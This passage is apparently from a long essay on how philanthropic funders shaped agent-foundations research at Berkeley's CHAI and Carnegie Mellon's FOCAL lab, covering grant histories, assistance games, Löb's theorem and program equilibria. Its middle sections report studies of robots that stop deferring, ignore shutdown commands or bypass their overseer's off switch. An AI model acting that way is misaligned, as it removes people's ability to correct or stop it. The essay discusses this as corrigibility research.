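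Myers estimated that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to shift a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation. An earlier version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the figure as an extra $1 million a year. The shift is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine on rhesus monkeys and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

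Part of that price may reflect the topics themselves. NIH staff told Myers that they issue calls to fill gaps in what they fund, so the calls may have covered subjects that scientists already disliked. Philanthropists may face the same extra cost, since they also look for neglected problems. Paying it can still be worthwhile. Myers suggests in the published paper that calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost, but in the 2018 version judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar.

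### People or projects?

A funder could also pay good scientists to study whatever they think best. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared biomedical scientists funded this way by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute gives its investigators longer support and more freedom, and it tolerates early failure. The NIH expects more concrete proposals and reviews them sooner. Azoulay and his colleagues weighted the NIH group to resemble the institute's investigators, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

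They estimated that the institute's support increased the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Its investigators were also more likely to change direction, and they published more papers that had little impact. These low-impact papers are important evidence that the institute did more than pick rising stars, since one would expect that alone to produce more highly cited papers but not more low-impact ones.

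Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a critique of this research, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. It adds that the institute supports a narrow elite, so other funders may not get the same results with ordinary professors. The institute's grants are also larger as well as longer and freer, so nobody can say which feature caused the effect.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate two of those features, size and length. They surveyed professors in all major fields of science at about 150 American institutions, asking each how an imaginary grant of random size and length would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on anyone else. Larger grants encouraged people to expand their existing projects, while smaller grants encouraged them to explore.

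All of these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15–30% altered the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design affects who applies for it more than it affects what the winners do. But they asked people what they would do, and people may not know. They also let the imaginary money go to any project, so the survey can't show what happens when a funder insists on a topic.

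### From vaccines to theorems

Moving to a new topic can be expensive for biomedical scientists, even those eager to do it, because a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. Theorists have little to buy. The $1 million a year in Myers's early estimate would have funded almost 14 students for two semesters on DiGiovanni's original terms.

Philanthropists may not be able to redirect theorists cheaply. A game theorist who takes up logical uncertainty has to learn a lot of mathematical logic, and may not find it interesting. Theorists also have less reason to seek grants, since a tenured philosopher can keep writing papers on any subject without one, whereas a virologist might have no laboratory. Grants to theorists are therefore more likely to change how many students work on a problem, and how many hours the professor has for it, than what she thinks is worth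 studying.

Students are probably easier to influence because they haven't yet spent years on something else. But changing disciplines, as many people in agent foundations do, has drawbacks even for students. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that doctoral programmes are less likely to admit applicants from other fields, and that those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field appears to remove about three-quarters of the admissions disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive. If the same is true of agent foundations, a professor who takes up the subject can help students get into a department, in addition to supervising those she can fund.

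First grants also matter because philanthropists tend to keep funding the institutions they already support. In *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022) used American tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace more than 900,000 grants to universities and research institutions. They found that 69% of funders who supported an institution one year did so again the next, compared with the 8% expected if funders chose at random. After seven years of support, the chance of another grant was almost 90%, though the typical amount hardly changed. A problem that attracts a philanthropist early may therefore stay funded for a long time, even if it is no longer the best choice.

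Shekhtman and colleagues also found that two funders with one recipient in common were 135 times more likely than a random pair to share another. The overlap among the six funders in agent foundations is therefore not unusual. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) found that, in research on the gene-editing technology, philanthropists concentrated on particular developments while government agencies spread their money more widely. But the evidence came from the acknowledgements in scientific papers, and an acknowledgement doesn't show whether the work would have happened without the funding.

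### Three explanations

University research and philanthropic funding grew together, and three possible explanations each predict different evidence. Funders may have noticed that professors already had the people and results to make the research tractable. Funding may instead have made the research tractable by paying for people and time without which nobody would have made progress. Or the topics may have already existed, and funding determined which of them grew.

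| Evidence | Funding followed tractability | Funding created tractability | Funding selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grant | The group is already publishing good results on the problem | The group has nobody on the problem, or is stuck | The group works on several topics, and the later winner doesn't stand out |
| After the grant | Work continues at much the same pace | New people, topics or results appear | The funded topic grows faster than the others |
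| Applicants whom funders refuse | They solve similar problems anyway | They make little progress | They move to topics that somebody will pay for |

Suppose a laboratory publishes six papers a year on auctions and two on games between programs, and a funder then pays for two students to work on program games. If the laboratory still publishes two papers a year on program games, the grant probably replaced money the laboratory would have found elsewhere. If it publishes five, the grant expanded its work on the topic but didn't start it. If auction papers also fall from six to three, the total hasn't changed, and the grant has shifted the laboratory's attention from auctions to program games. Showing that the money made the problem tractable would take stronger evidence, such as a kind of theorem that neither this laboratory nor its unfunded rivals had been able to prove.

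Dates can be a poor guide to whether a grant caused a piece of research. A paper that appears six months after a grant was probably under way before it. A professor may also take up a topic because she has heard that funders like it, in which case the prospect of money caused work that began before the grant.

Failures would also help to distinguish between the explanations, as they did for Azoulay and his colleagues. A funder that pays people to attempt problems nobody knows how to solve should have more disappointing projects than one that backs only work already going well. Unfortunately, this is hard to check because mathematicians rarely publish their failed proofs.

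The same grant can both select for an existing interest and create new work. DiGiovanni was already interested in multi-agent learning, and the fund chose him partly because of the research he had shown it, so the money can't be credited with his interest, though it can be credited with the 225 hours if his estimate was right. For established professors, selection is a better starting guess than creation, because the biomedical evidence shows that even large sums change what they study only slightly.

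## Did Berkeley's research problems come from its funders or its professors?

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its director was Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. CHAI's research mostly resembles Russell's earlier work, as we would expect if even large sums rarely change what established scientists study. But the mathematician Andrew Critch also brought some problems to the centre from MIRI, and Russell's earlier interests explain those less well.

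### What Russell was already working on

In the early 1990s, Russell wanted to know what it means for a machine to act well when it has limited time to compute. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), he and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the whole program rather than each decision it makes. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better on average in the same environment.

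Their example was a mail-sorting machine that receives a letter every second. A program that reads 95% of addresses correctly but takes two seconds per letter misses half the letters, so it sorts only 47.5% of the mail correctly. A faster program that takes one second and reads 80% correctly sorts 80% of the mail. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program can keep up and is the better choice. Every machine has a best possible program, so this standard, unlike perfect rationality, can always be met.

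Russell also worked on inferring goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward that its designer has chosen. In 1998 Russell proposed the reverse problem of watching someone act and working out what reward they are pursuing. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also pointed out that a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine what someone wants, and the observer has to add assumptions.

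By 2015 Russell was applying these ideas to AI safety, with a grant of about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute for a project called *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. The title combined his two older interests (metareasoning is deciding how long to go on thinking). He therefore had philanthropic money for the subject before Open Philanthropy offered him a centre.

### Assistance games

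In June 2016, two months before the big grant, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, posted *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The paper begins from a flaw in the earlier approach. If a robot watches someone fetch coffee every morning, infers the reward and adopts it as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself when it should be trying to get coffee for the person.

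The paper's solution was the assistance game, which it called a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game. The robot's score depends on the person's goal, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over what that goal might be.

In an ordinary demonstration, the person does the task as well as she can and the robot copies her. The paper showed that this generally isn't the best way for them to play. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains why with an example. A woman makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth somewhere between nothing and $1 to her, a staple is worth $1 minus that amount, and only she knows the figure.

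Suppose a paperclip is worth 53 cents and a staple 47 cents. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.06, rather than one of each, worth $1. But if the robot sees two paperclips, it will make 90 more, and the total will be worth 92 × $0.53 = $48.76. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 more of each, and the total will be worth $51. She does better by making one of each, although they are worth slightly less, because the robot learns more from them. In the equilibrium, she makes two paperclips only if each is worth more than about 55.4 cents (51/92 of a dollar).

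Each player could go on reasoning indefinitely about what the other will think. The 2016 paper made this more manageable by proving that the best pair of strategies is the solution to a planning problem for a single agent, who has to track only the state of the world and the robot's current beliefs about the goal. That planning problem is still too hard to solve exactly unless the game is small.

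### When does a robot leave its off switch alone?

The same four people posted *The Off-Switch Game* on 24 November 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. That was about three months after the grant, so the work was probably well under way before much of the money had been spent.

The game is a very short assistance game. If a robot's action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −12, taking it is worth 1.2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and letting a well-informed person veto it is worth 6. The robot gains 4.8 by leaving her in control instead of acting without her, which is the expected harm she prevents.

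Such a person's veto is never harmful, whatever numbers are chosen. If *U* is the unknown value of the action, deferring to her is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), because her veto replaces every negative outcome with zero. Acting alone is worth either the average of *U* or zero, whichever is larger, and this is never more than the value of deferring. The two are equal only if the robot is already sure whether the action is good or bad.

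The robot's reason to defer therefore shrinks as it learns. Say it has watched the person for years and now gives the same action a 99% chance of being good. Acting is worth 9.78 and asking is worth 9.9, so asking gains only 0.12. If interrupting her reduces the value by 0.2, the robot should stop asking. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference. Bypassing her isn't a problem if the robot's beliefs are right, since she would almost always have agreed. But people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers made a mistake, and a robot with mistaken beliefs may be just as confident.

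In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey built examples in which a robot ignores a command to shut down. If the designers leave the true goal out of the list of goals the robot considers possible, it may become certain of something false and disobey. Carey argued that obeying such commands should depend on one small part of the system being right, not on the designers having specified every possible human goal correctly.

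The robot also has less reason to defer to a person who often makes bad decisions. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), the doctoral student Smitha Milli and three of the centre's researchers showed that if people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their inferred preferences can do better than one that follows every order. They also found that this advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the person is wrong, and suggested erring towards obedience.

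MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, described the off-switch problem before Russell's group did. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they tried to design an agent that is indifferent to being shut down and found no satisfactory way to do it. Russell's group answered their question with a method that Russell had been developing since 1998, and neither the question nor the method came from Open Philanthropy.

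### What did the 2016 grant change?

The grant turned one professor's interest into an organisation. Besides Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, its founding researchers were the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan.

Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the centre "may" study. One was how to learn human values from several sources at once, such as text and video. Another was how to define a goal in terms that are vague or hard to observe, such as "health" or "death". The other two were the structure of human values, including the effects of people's inconsistency and limited computing power, and conceptual questions such as how to trade off different people's interests. The list resembles Russell's recent work so closely that he probably supplied it.

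The list also has no separate entry for bounded optimality, the study of how an agent should act with limited computing power. It mentions limited computation only as a feature of human values. Yet at least four of the eight founding researchers had worked on the subject. Russell had studied bounded-optimal programs, Halpern had analysed games in which computation lowers a player's utility, and Griffiths and Baveja had both used similar ideas to explain human thinking. If the grant had simply paid these researchers to continue their earlier work, bounded optimality should have had its own entry.

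This fits the explanation that funders selected among topics professors already had. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and Russell's work on human values was more obviously connected to those risks than his work on mail sorters. But Russell may have made the same choice himself. He had been warning publicly about machines with badly specified goals since at least 2014, and he could well have moved further in that direction with ordinary research money.

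Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly for reasons unrelated to any particular research problem. It hoped a centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and move into it, let those already interested spend more time on it, and give the field a secure place within mainstream AI. Its early research on how new academic fields begin suggested that successful philanthropists very often pay for centres. It also trusted Russell, who seemed more focused on the risks of AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority that it knew of.

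Open Philanthropy understood that Russell wouldn't announce a centre of this kind without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other likely donor in the near future. He already had about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, about $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, and money from the Future of Life Institute. But the Leverhulme grant was spread over ten years, or $150,000 a year, and he had already committed most of the other money or soon would.

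Russell's only other real prospect of funding was the US National Science Foundation. He had applied for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition for its grants is fierce, and Open Philanthropy chose not to wait for the decision, which was months away. If the application had succeeded, Berkeley might have had a similar centre a year or so later, perhaps with less interest in catastrophic risks. If it had failed, Russell would probably have gone on writing papers about assistance games with a few students. Open Philanthropy's funding therefore made a large difference to the centre but little difference to its central idea.

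The grant averaged $1.11 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so he still had to raise money elsewhere. Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. Growth and reputation are sensible measures for a funder trying to build a field, whereas one trying to get a particular problem solved would have made a forecast about that problem.

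Some of the students went on to help build the field. Hadfield-Menell now leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which has received a $30,000 Open Philanthropy grant through BERI. Adam Gleave, who did his doctorate at CHAI, co-founded FAR AI, a research charity that works mostly with trained models. In the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $3.09 million for FAR AI, slightly more than it has recommended for CHAI and its staff across all its rounds.

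### The renewal, and what came after it

Open Philanthropy added $200,000 in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs. In January 2021 it renewed its support for another five years. The renewal is now $11,955,246, or about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual amount of the first grant. Open Philanthropy changed the figure in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put the funder's total support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022, and the direct grants now total $17.7 million, so the change probably added about $600,000.

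The renewal's stated purpose was to expand research and student training. Nick Beckstead, who had also led the review of MIRI, was the grant investigator. The funder again named no theorem or topic that it wanted in return.

More money came through BERI, and nearly all of Open Philanthropy's share paid for practical help. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for machine learning engineers because professors and students had said they could make more progress with engineering support. According to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, it gave another $705,000 in November 2019, partly for another year of support for researchers BERI had hired. It later gave $500,000 for interns' stipends, software and computing.

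| Date | Donor and route | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5,555,550 | Launch, over five years |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy, through BERI | $403,890 | Support services |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy, through BERI | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy, through BERI | $705,000 | Machine learning researchers and general help |
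| Late 2020 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $779,000 | General support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $11,955,246 | Renewal, over five years |
| Early 2021 | Tallinn, through the fund | $898,000 | Andrew Critch |
| Late 2021 | Tallinn and Jed McCaleb, through the fund and BERI | $498,000 | BERI's work with the centre |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy, through BERI | More than $1.1 million | Computing cluster |
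| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy, through BERI | $500,000 | Interns |
| Late 2022 | Tallinn, through the fund and BERI | $168,000 | BERI's work with the centre |
| Early 2023 | Tallinn, through the fund and BERI | $631,000 | BERI's work with the centre |

These grants come to about $23.6 million. Open Philanthropy provided roughly seven-eighths of it and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors the rest.

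The renewal's five years ended in early 2026, and no third grant of that kind is publicly known. CHAI may still have some of the money, since universities can often get extra time to spend a grant. Open Philanthropy's newer Berkeley grants went to individual laboratories instead. In February 2025 it gave $775,000 to Dragan's laboratory, which studies how AI agents can work with and around people (Open Philanthropy, *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*). In May 2025 it gave Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing power (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*). In June 2025 it gave $499,597 for a study of how the most capable AI models behave (Good Ventures, *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*).

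Open Philanthropy committed almost $3.9 million at Berkeley in five months, most of it for work on trained models. A theorist at CHAI could use the centre's general funds to pursue almost anything, but has little use for a grant that buys computers for other researchers. If nothing replaces the renewal, theory at the centre will depend more on whether Russell can raise money elsewhere.

### Critch's theorem

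Critch worked at MIRI before he joined CHAI. His best-known result from his time at MIRI is about games between programs that can read each other's code, and it filled a serious gap in MIRI's earlier work on cooperation.

The earlier work relied on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any mathematical statement *P*, if a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can also prove *P*. In one example, two identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. They seem certain to deadlock, since each is waiting for the other.

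Let *P* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If *P* had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The proof system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove *P* itself, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This argument sets no limit on how long the programs can search. A real program has to stop at some point, say after checking every proof of up to *k* characters, and the proof that Löb's theorem guarantees might be longer than that. In a February 2016 preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch proved a version for programs with such limits.

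The idea was to deal with every value of *k* at once. A single general proof of fixed length covers all sufficiently large limits. To apply it to one particular limit, a program needs a little space to write that limit down (a million is only 20 binary digits) and some overhead for reasoning about proofs. As *k* grows, the space available grows much faster than the space required, so once the limit is high enough, the proof fits and the programs cooperate. The theorem doesn't make the search quick, however, and checking every proof of up to a million characters is far beyond any computer.

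The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a revised version in 2019. Three years later, Critch, Russell and Michael Dennis, a doctoral student at CHAI, used the theorem in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, which treats programs as a model for institutions that can read each other's rules. One of its surprising results concerns a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. This program looks more generous than the one that cooperates only if it finds a proof of cooperation, which does cooperate with a copy of itself, but two copies of the generous-looking program both defect. To see why, let *P* now be "both programs defect". If *P* had a short enough proof, both would find it and defect, so by the same reasoning *P* is provable, and they do defect.

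Russell's name is on the 2022 paper, but nothing in his earlier research leads to Löb's theorem. Critch brought the subject to Berkeley, along with a line of work on machines that serve several people. In a 2017 preprint, he asked how a machine should act for two people who have different beliefs as well as different goals. He proved that if neither person can do better without the other doing worse, the machine must gradually give more weight to whoever predicts events better. If they start with equal weight, one gives rain an 80% chance and the other 40%, and it rains, the first person's goals then count twice as much as the second's. Critch and Russell developed this work further with Nishant Desai in 2018, a year before the Survival and Flourishing Fund existed.

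### Did Tallinn's money bring the subject to Berkeley?

The fund recommended $779,000 for the whole of CHAI in late 2020, and then $898,000 for Critch alone in early 2021. It is unusual for one researcher's grant to be larger than his centre's. But this grant did not bring Critch to CHAI or start him on his research. CHAI's *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations"* (2020) already called him the centre's research scientist in May 2020. By the time of his grant, the bounded version of Löb's theorem was more than five years old, and Russell had been working with him for several years.

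The grant could still have mattered a lot. Russell has tenure, and Berkeley would keep paying him whatever funders thought of assistance games. But research scientists usually depend on outside grants for their salaries, so without a donor Critch might have had to leave or work on something easier to fund. If so, the fund kept an existing line of research going at Berkeley, and the 2022 paper is the kind of result it paid for.

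Critch also had close ties to the fund that recommended his grant. He co-founded BERI in 2017 and was its first executive director. He helped set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose original $2 million from Tallinn came through BERI. The fund then recommended $898,000 for him and, between 2021 and 2023, another $1.3 million for BERI to help the centre where he worked. The fund's conflict-of-interest rules may have kept Critch out of the decision on his own grant. But the people who decided were his colleagues and knew his work well, and a stranger with an equally good theorem would have had a much harder time getting the money.

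The fund gave Critch general support, and his interests were changing. In May 2020 CHAI announced the report he wrote with the machine learning researcher David Krueger. It surveys twenty-nine research directions and introduces the idea of "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that could transform the world as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop. It gives much more attention than assistance games do to situations with many people and many machines. In 2022 Critch co-founded a company, Encultured AI, and by 2024 he was publicly explaining why he had moved into healthcare technology. When a donor gives a researcher general support, the donor's funding for a subject can end because that researcher loses interest in it.

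The fund's recommendations include no grant for CHAI after early 2023. Its later Berkeley grants were for other subjects. In 2024 it recommended $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a computer scientist known for work on health and inequality. In 2026 it recommended $297,000 for a healthcare AI project and $15,000 for a workshop on AI and public feedback. It also recommended $198,000 over two years for BERI's work with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The fund never had a policy of supporting agent foundations at Berkeley. It supported a centre and a mathematician that its assessors liked, and when they stopped recommending those grants, it did not support another Berkeley theorist instead.

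### Theory at CHAI in 2025 and 2026

Research on assistance games has lasted longer than any one funder's enthusiasm for it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani, Russell and colleagues, appeared at a major AI conference in 2025. It drops the assumption that the person knows everything the robot knows. Its uncomfortable result is that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid giving her the chance to switch it off.

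A made-up case shows how that can happen. A robot is due to update either an office's payroll system or its backups, and only the robot knows which. Only the manager knows whether the office is open that day. All four combinations are equally likely. Updating the payroll system is worth +5 if the office is open and −1 if it is closed. Updating the backups is worth −20 if the office is open and +10 if it is closed. The robot can ask permission but can't explain which update it means.

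If the robot always asks, the manager's best policy is to refuse when the office is open and agree when it is closed, which is worth 2.25 on average. The robot can raise that to 3.5 by updating payroll without asking and asking only about backups, so that she knows what each request is for. Both want the same outcome and neither has made a mistake, yet the robot bypasses her half the time, and in half of those cases she would have stopped it. If the robot could tell her which update it meant, always asking would be worth 3.75, and it would have no reason to bypass her. But the paper also proves that partial communication can sometimes make the robot defer less.

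Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Russell studied a different reason to ask for help. Most theories of learning assume that a machine can recover from its mistakes, so it can try everything. But some mistakes are permanent, and small risks add up. A machine that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe at each step has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 steps. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), they proved that in general a machine must either keep asking a mentor at a steady rate for ever or face almost certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the machine can ask less and less often and still behave almost as safely as the mentor.

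Other members of the centre have made assistance games work on a larger scale. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without being told what they wanted to build. The game allowed more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The assistant planned ahead while predicting the player's next moves and likely goal, and players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. In 2016 the theory could handle only toy problems, so this is decent evidence that years of students' time and computing power made assistance games more tractable. Philanthropists paid for much of that time and computing power.

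Theory is now only part of what the centre does. CHAI invited about 250 people to its June 2026 workshop on California's coast and asked for posters in fifteen areas (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). The areas included assistance games, cooperative AI, and "bounded rationality and rational agent architectures", the subject the 2016 list had left out. Most of the others, such as interpretability, AI governance and guardrails for language models, are outside agent foundations.

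Support for individual students may matter more if the centre's general funding shrinks. In November 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation chose Rachel Freedman, a doctoral student at the centre, for its new fellowship (CHAI, *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow*, 2024). A month later, Scott Emmons and Russell published a paper on assistance games with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon. They proved that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what a person can observe, even when both play perfectly.

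## Why did a Carnegie Mellon lab take up games between programs?

That paper's two Carnegie Mellon authors, Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, run the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), Conitzer as director and Oesterheld, his doctoral student, as assistant director. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) described the lab's main interest as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which every machine does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. He wanted to know whether the differences between machines and people could help avoid these tragedies. People can read a program's code, run it in advance, copy it or wipe its memory, and most of the lab's topics start from one of these facts. Conitzer and Oesterheld had worked on several of these topics before the lab existed.

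### Who paid for the lab?

Conitzer finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2006 and became a professor at Duke University. In about 2020, Critch counted his group at Duke among the main academic centres of agent foundations. Conitzer returned to Carnegie Mellon in 2022 to lead FOCAL. Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* announced $3 million for his work there from the Center for Emerging Risk Research and $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation's own money came from the centre, a Swiss association, so both gifts had the same source.

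Neither funder named a problem that it wanted the lab to solve. The centre said only that cooperation should be an important part of AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation wanted the lab to lay the foundations of a decision theory and game theory for advanced machines, and to run workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

Oesterheld had his own funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity he had previously worked for. Its fund gave him $50,000 for his doctoral studies in August 2021 and another $50,000 later. The fund's managers expected the money to free up time for research and let him visit collaborators more often. They thought this especially valuable because he would probably move to a new lab at Carnegie Mellon, "which is focused on his current research priorities" (Center on Long-Term Risk). One of the managers, Emery Cooper, later wrote papers with him.

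Jaan Tallinn appears to have paid for some of the lab's work too, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list shows no grant to FOCAL. The list's only grants to Carnegie Mellon are $11,000 in 2021 and $244,000 in 2022, both from Tallinn, for the Laboratory for Social Minds. That is a separate group, led by Simon DeDeo, which studies human social behaviour. But Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a paper from FOCAL and a research fellowship, thank Tallinn's donor-advised fund at the charity Founders Pledge. (A donor-advised fund is an account from which a donor recommends gifts.)

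According to Kindora, a website that collects data on grants, Founders Pledge gave Carnegie Mellon $1 million for FOCAL. The site doesn't identify the original donor. It also lists a Founders Pledge grant of $2.179 million to the Alignment Research Center, exactly the amount the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Tallinn give that organisation in late 2022, so the $1 million was probably Tallinn's too. If so, the lab and its assistant director have received about $4.6 million, and the fund's list omits more than a fifth of it.

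### What the two had published before

In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), Oesterheld and Conitzer described a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Since she never predicts he will buy both, at least one box contains $3.

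A causal decision theorist reasons that one of the boxes must have at least a 50% chance of containing the money. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. But the box he buys contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, so on average it is worth 75 cents and he loses 25 cents per game. If he keeps reasoning the same way, he will keep playing.

Conitzer had also written about self-locating belief, which concerns people who don't know where or when they are. In the standard puzzle, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think, when she wakes, that the chance of heads is a half or a third. In a 2015 paper, Conitzer showed that if Sleeping Beauty follows evidential decision theory, a bookmaker can offer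 her bets that she will accept and that together guarantee her a loss.

The pair's work on safe Pareto improvements also came out in 2021. Suppose two firms let software agents bargain for them. Each agent can insist or give way, and if both insist, the firms fight a lawsuit that costs each firm 10. The firms can't predict how the agents will bargain, but they can agree in advance to replace the lawsuit with a quick arbitration that costs each firm 1, and instruct the agents to bargain exactly as if the cost were still 10.

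If the agents follow those instructions, they make the same choices as before, and only the cost of a clash changes. Each firm gains 1.8 on average if the agents would have clashed 20% of the time, and loses nothing if they would never have clashed. The owners therefore don't have to agree on a fair bargain, or even guess what the bargain will be. The difficulty is making sure the agents treat the arbitration as if it were the lawsuit.

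### The program that copies its opponent

Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) introduced εGroundedFairBot, the program that usually copies its simulated opponent. For example, suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The program cooperates outright with probability *p* = 0.1 and otherwise copies its simulated opponent's move.

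Two copies of the program simulate each other until one cooperates outright, so both players always get a payoff of 3. Each run has a one in ten chance of being the last, so there are 10 nested runs on average, including the outermost.

A player who submits a program that always defects gets 5 when the copying program cooperates outright and 1 when it copies. The average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the player would have done better to submit the copying program, which earns 3. If the copying program cooperates outright with probability *p*, constant defection earns an average of 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is less than 3 when *p* is below one half.

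But an opponent could also defect only occasionally, say in 1% of games. Against a program that cooperates almost every time, each defection raises the opponent's payoff by about 2, from 3 to 5. The simulated opponent also defects 1% of the time, and the copying program repeats that defection with probability 1 − *p*. Each repeated defection lowers the opponent's payoff by about 3, from 3 to 0. Occasional defection therefore doesn't raise the opponent's average payoff if 3(1 − *p*) is at least 2, so *p* can be at most one third.

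The same limit rules out every other rate of defection. An opponent that cooperates with probability *c* earns

1 + 4*p* + (3 − 5*p*)*c* − (1 − *p*)*c*²

on average. This equals 3 when *c* is 1. The curve bends downwards, and its slope at that point is 1 − 3*p*, so no lower value of *c* does better if *p* is at most one third. With *p* at 0.4, constant defection earns only 2.6, but a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02 and breaks the equilibrium.

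With a higher *p*, two copies need fewer runs, averaging three when *p* is one third. But the program also earns less against a constant defector, where its payoff is 1 − *p*. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent can exploit tit for tat only in the first round, and the copying program only when it cooperates outright.

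The program also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate whatever it did, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, host Daniel Filan called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that an unconditional cooperator may be a trap. Its author might have chosen at random between that program and a second one, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. This argument works when a strategist wrote the opponent, but it gives less reason to be generous to simple objects that nobody designed to play games.

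### Did the lab get further with program games?

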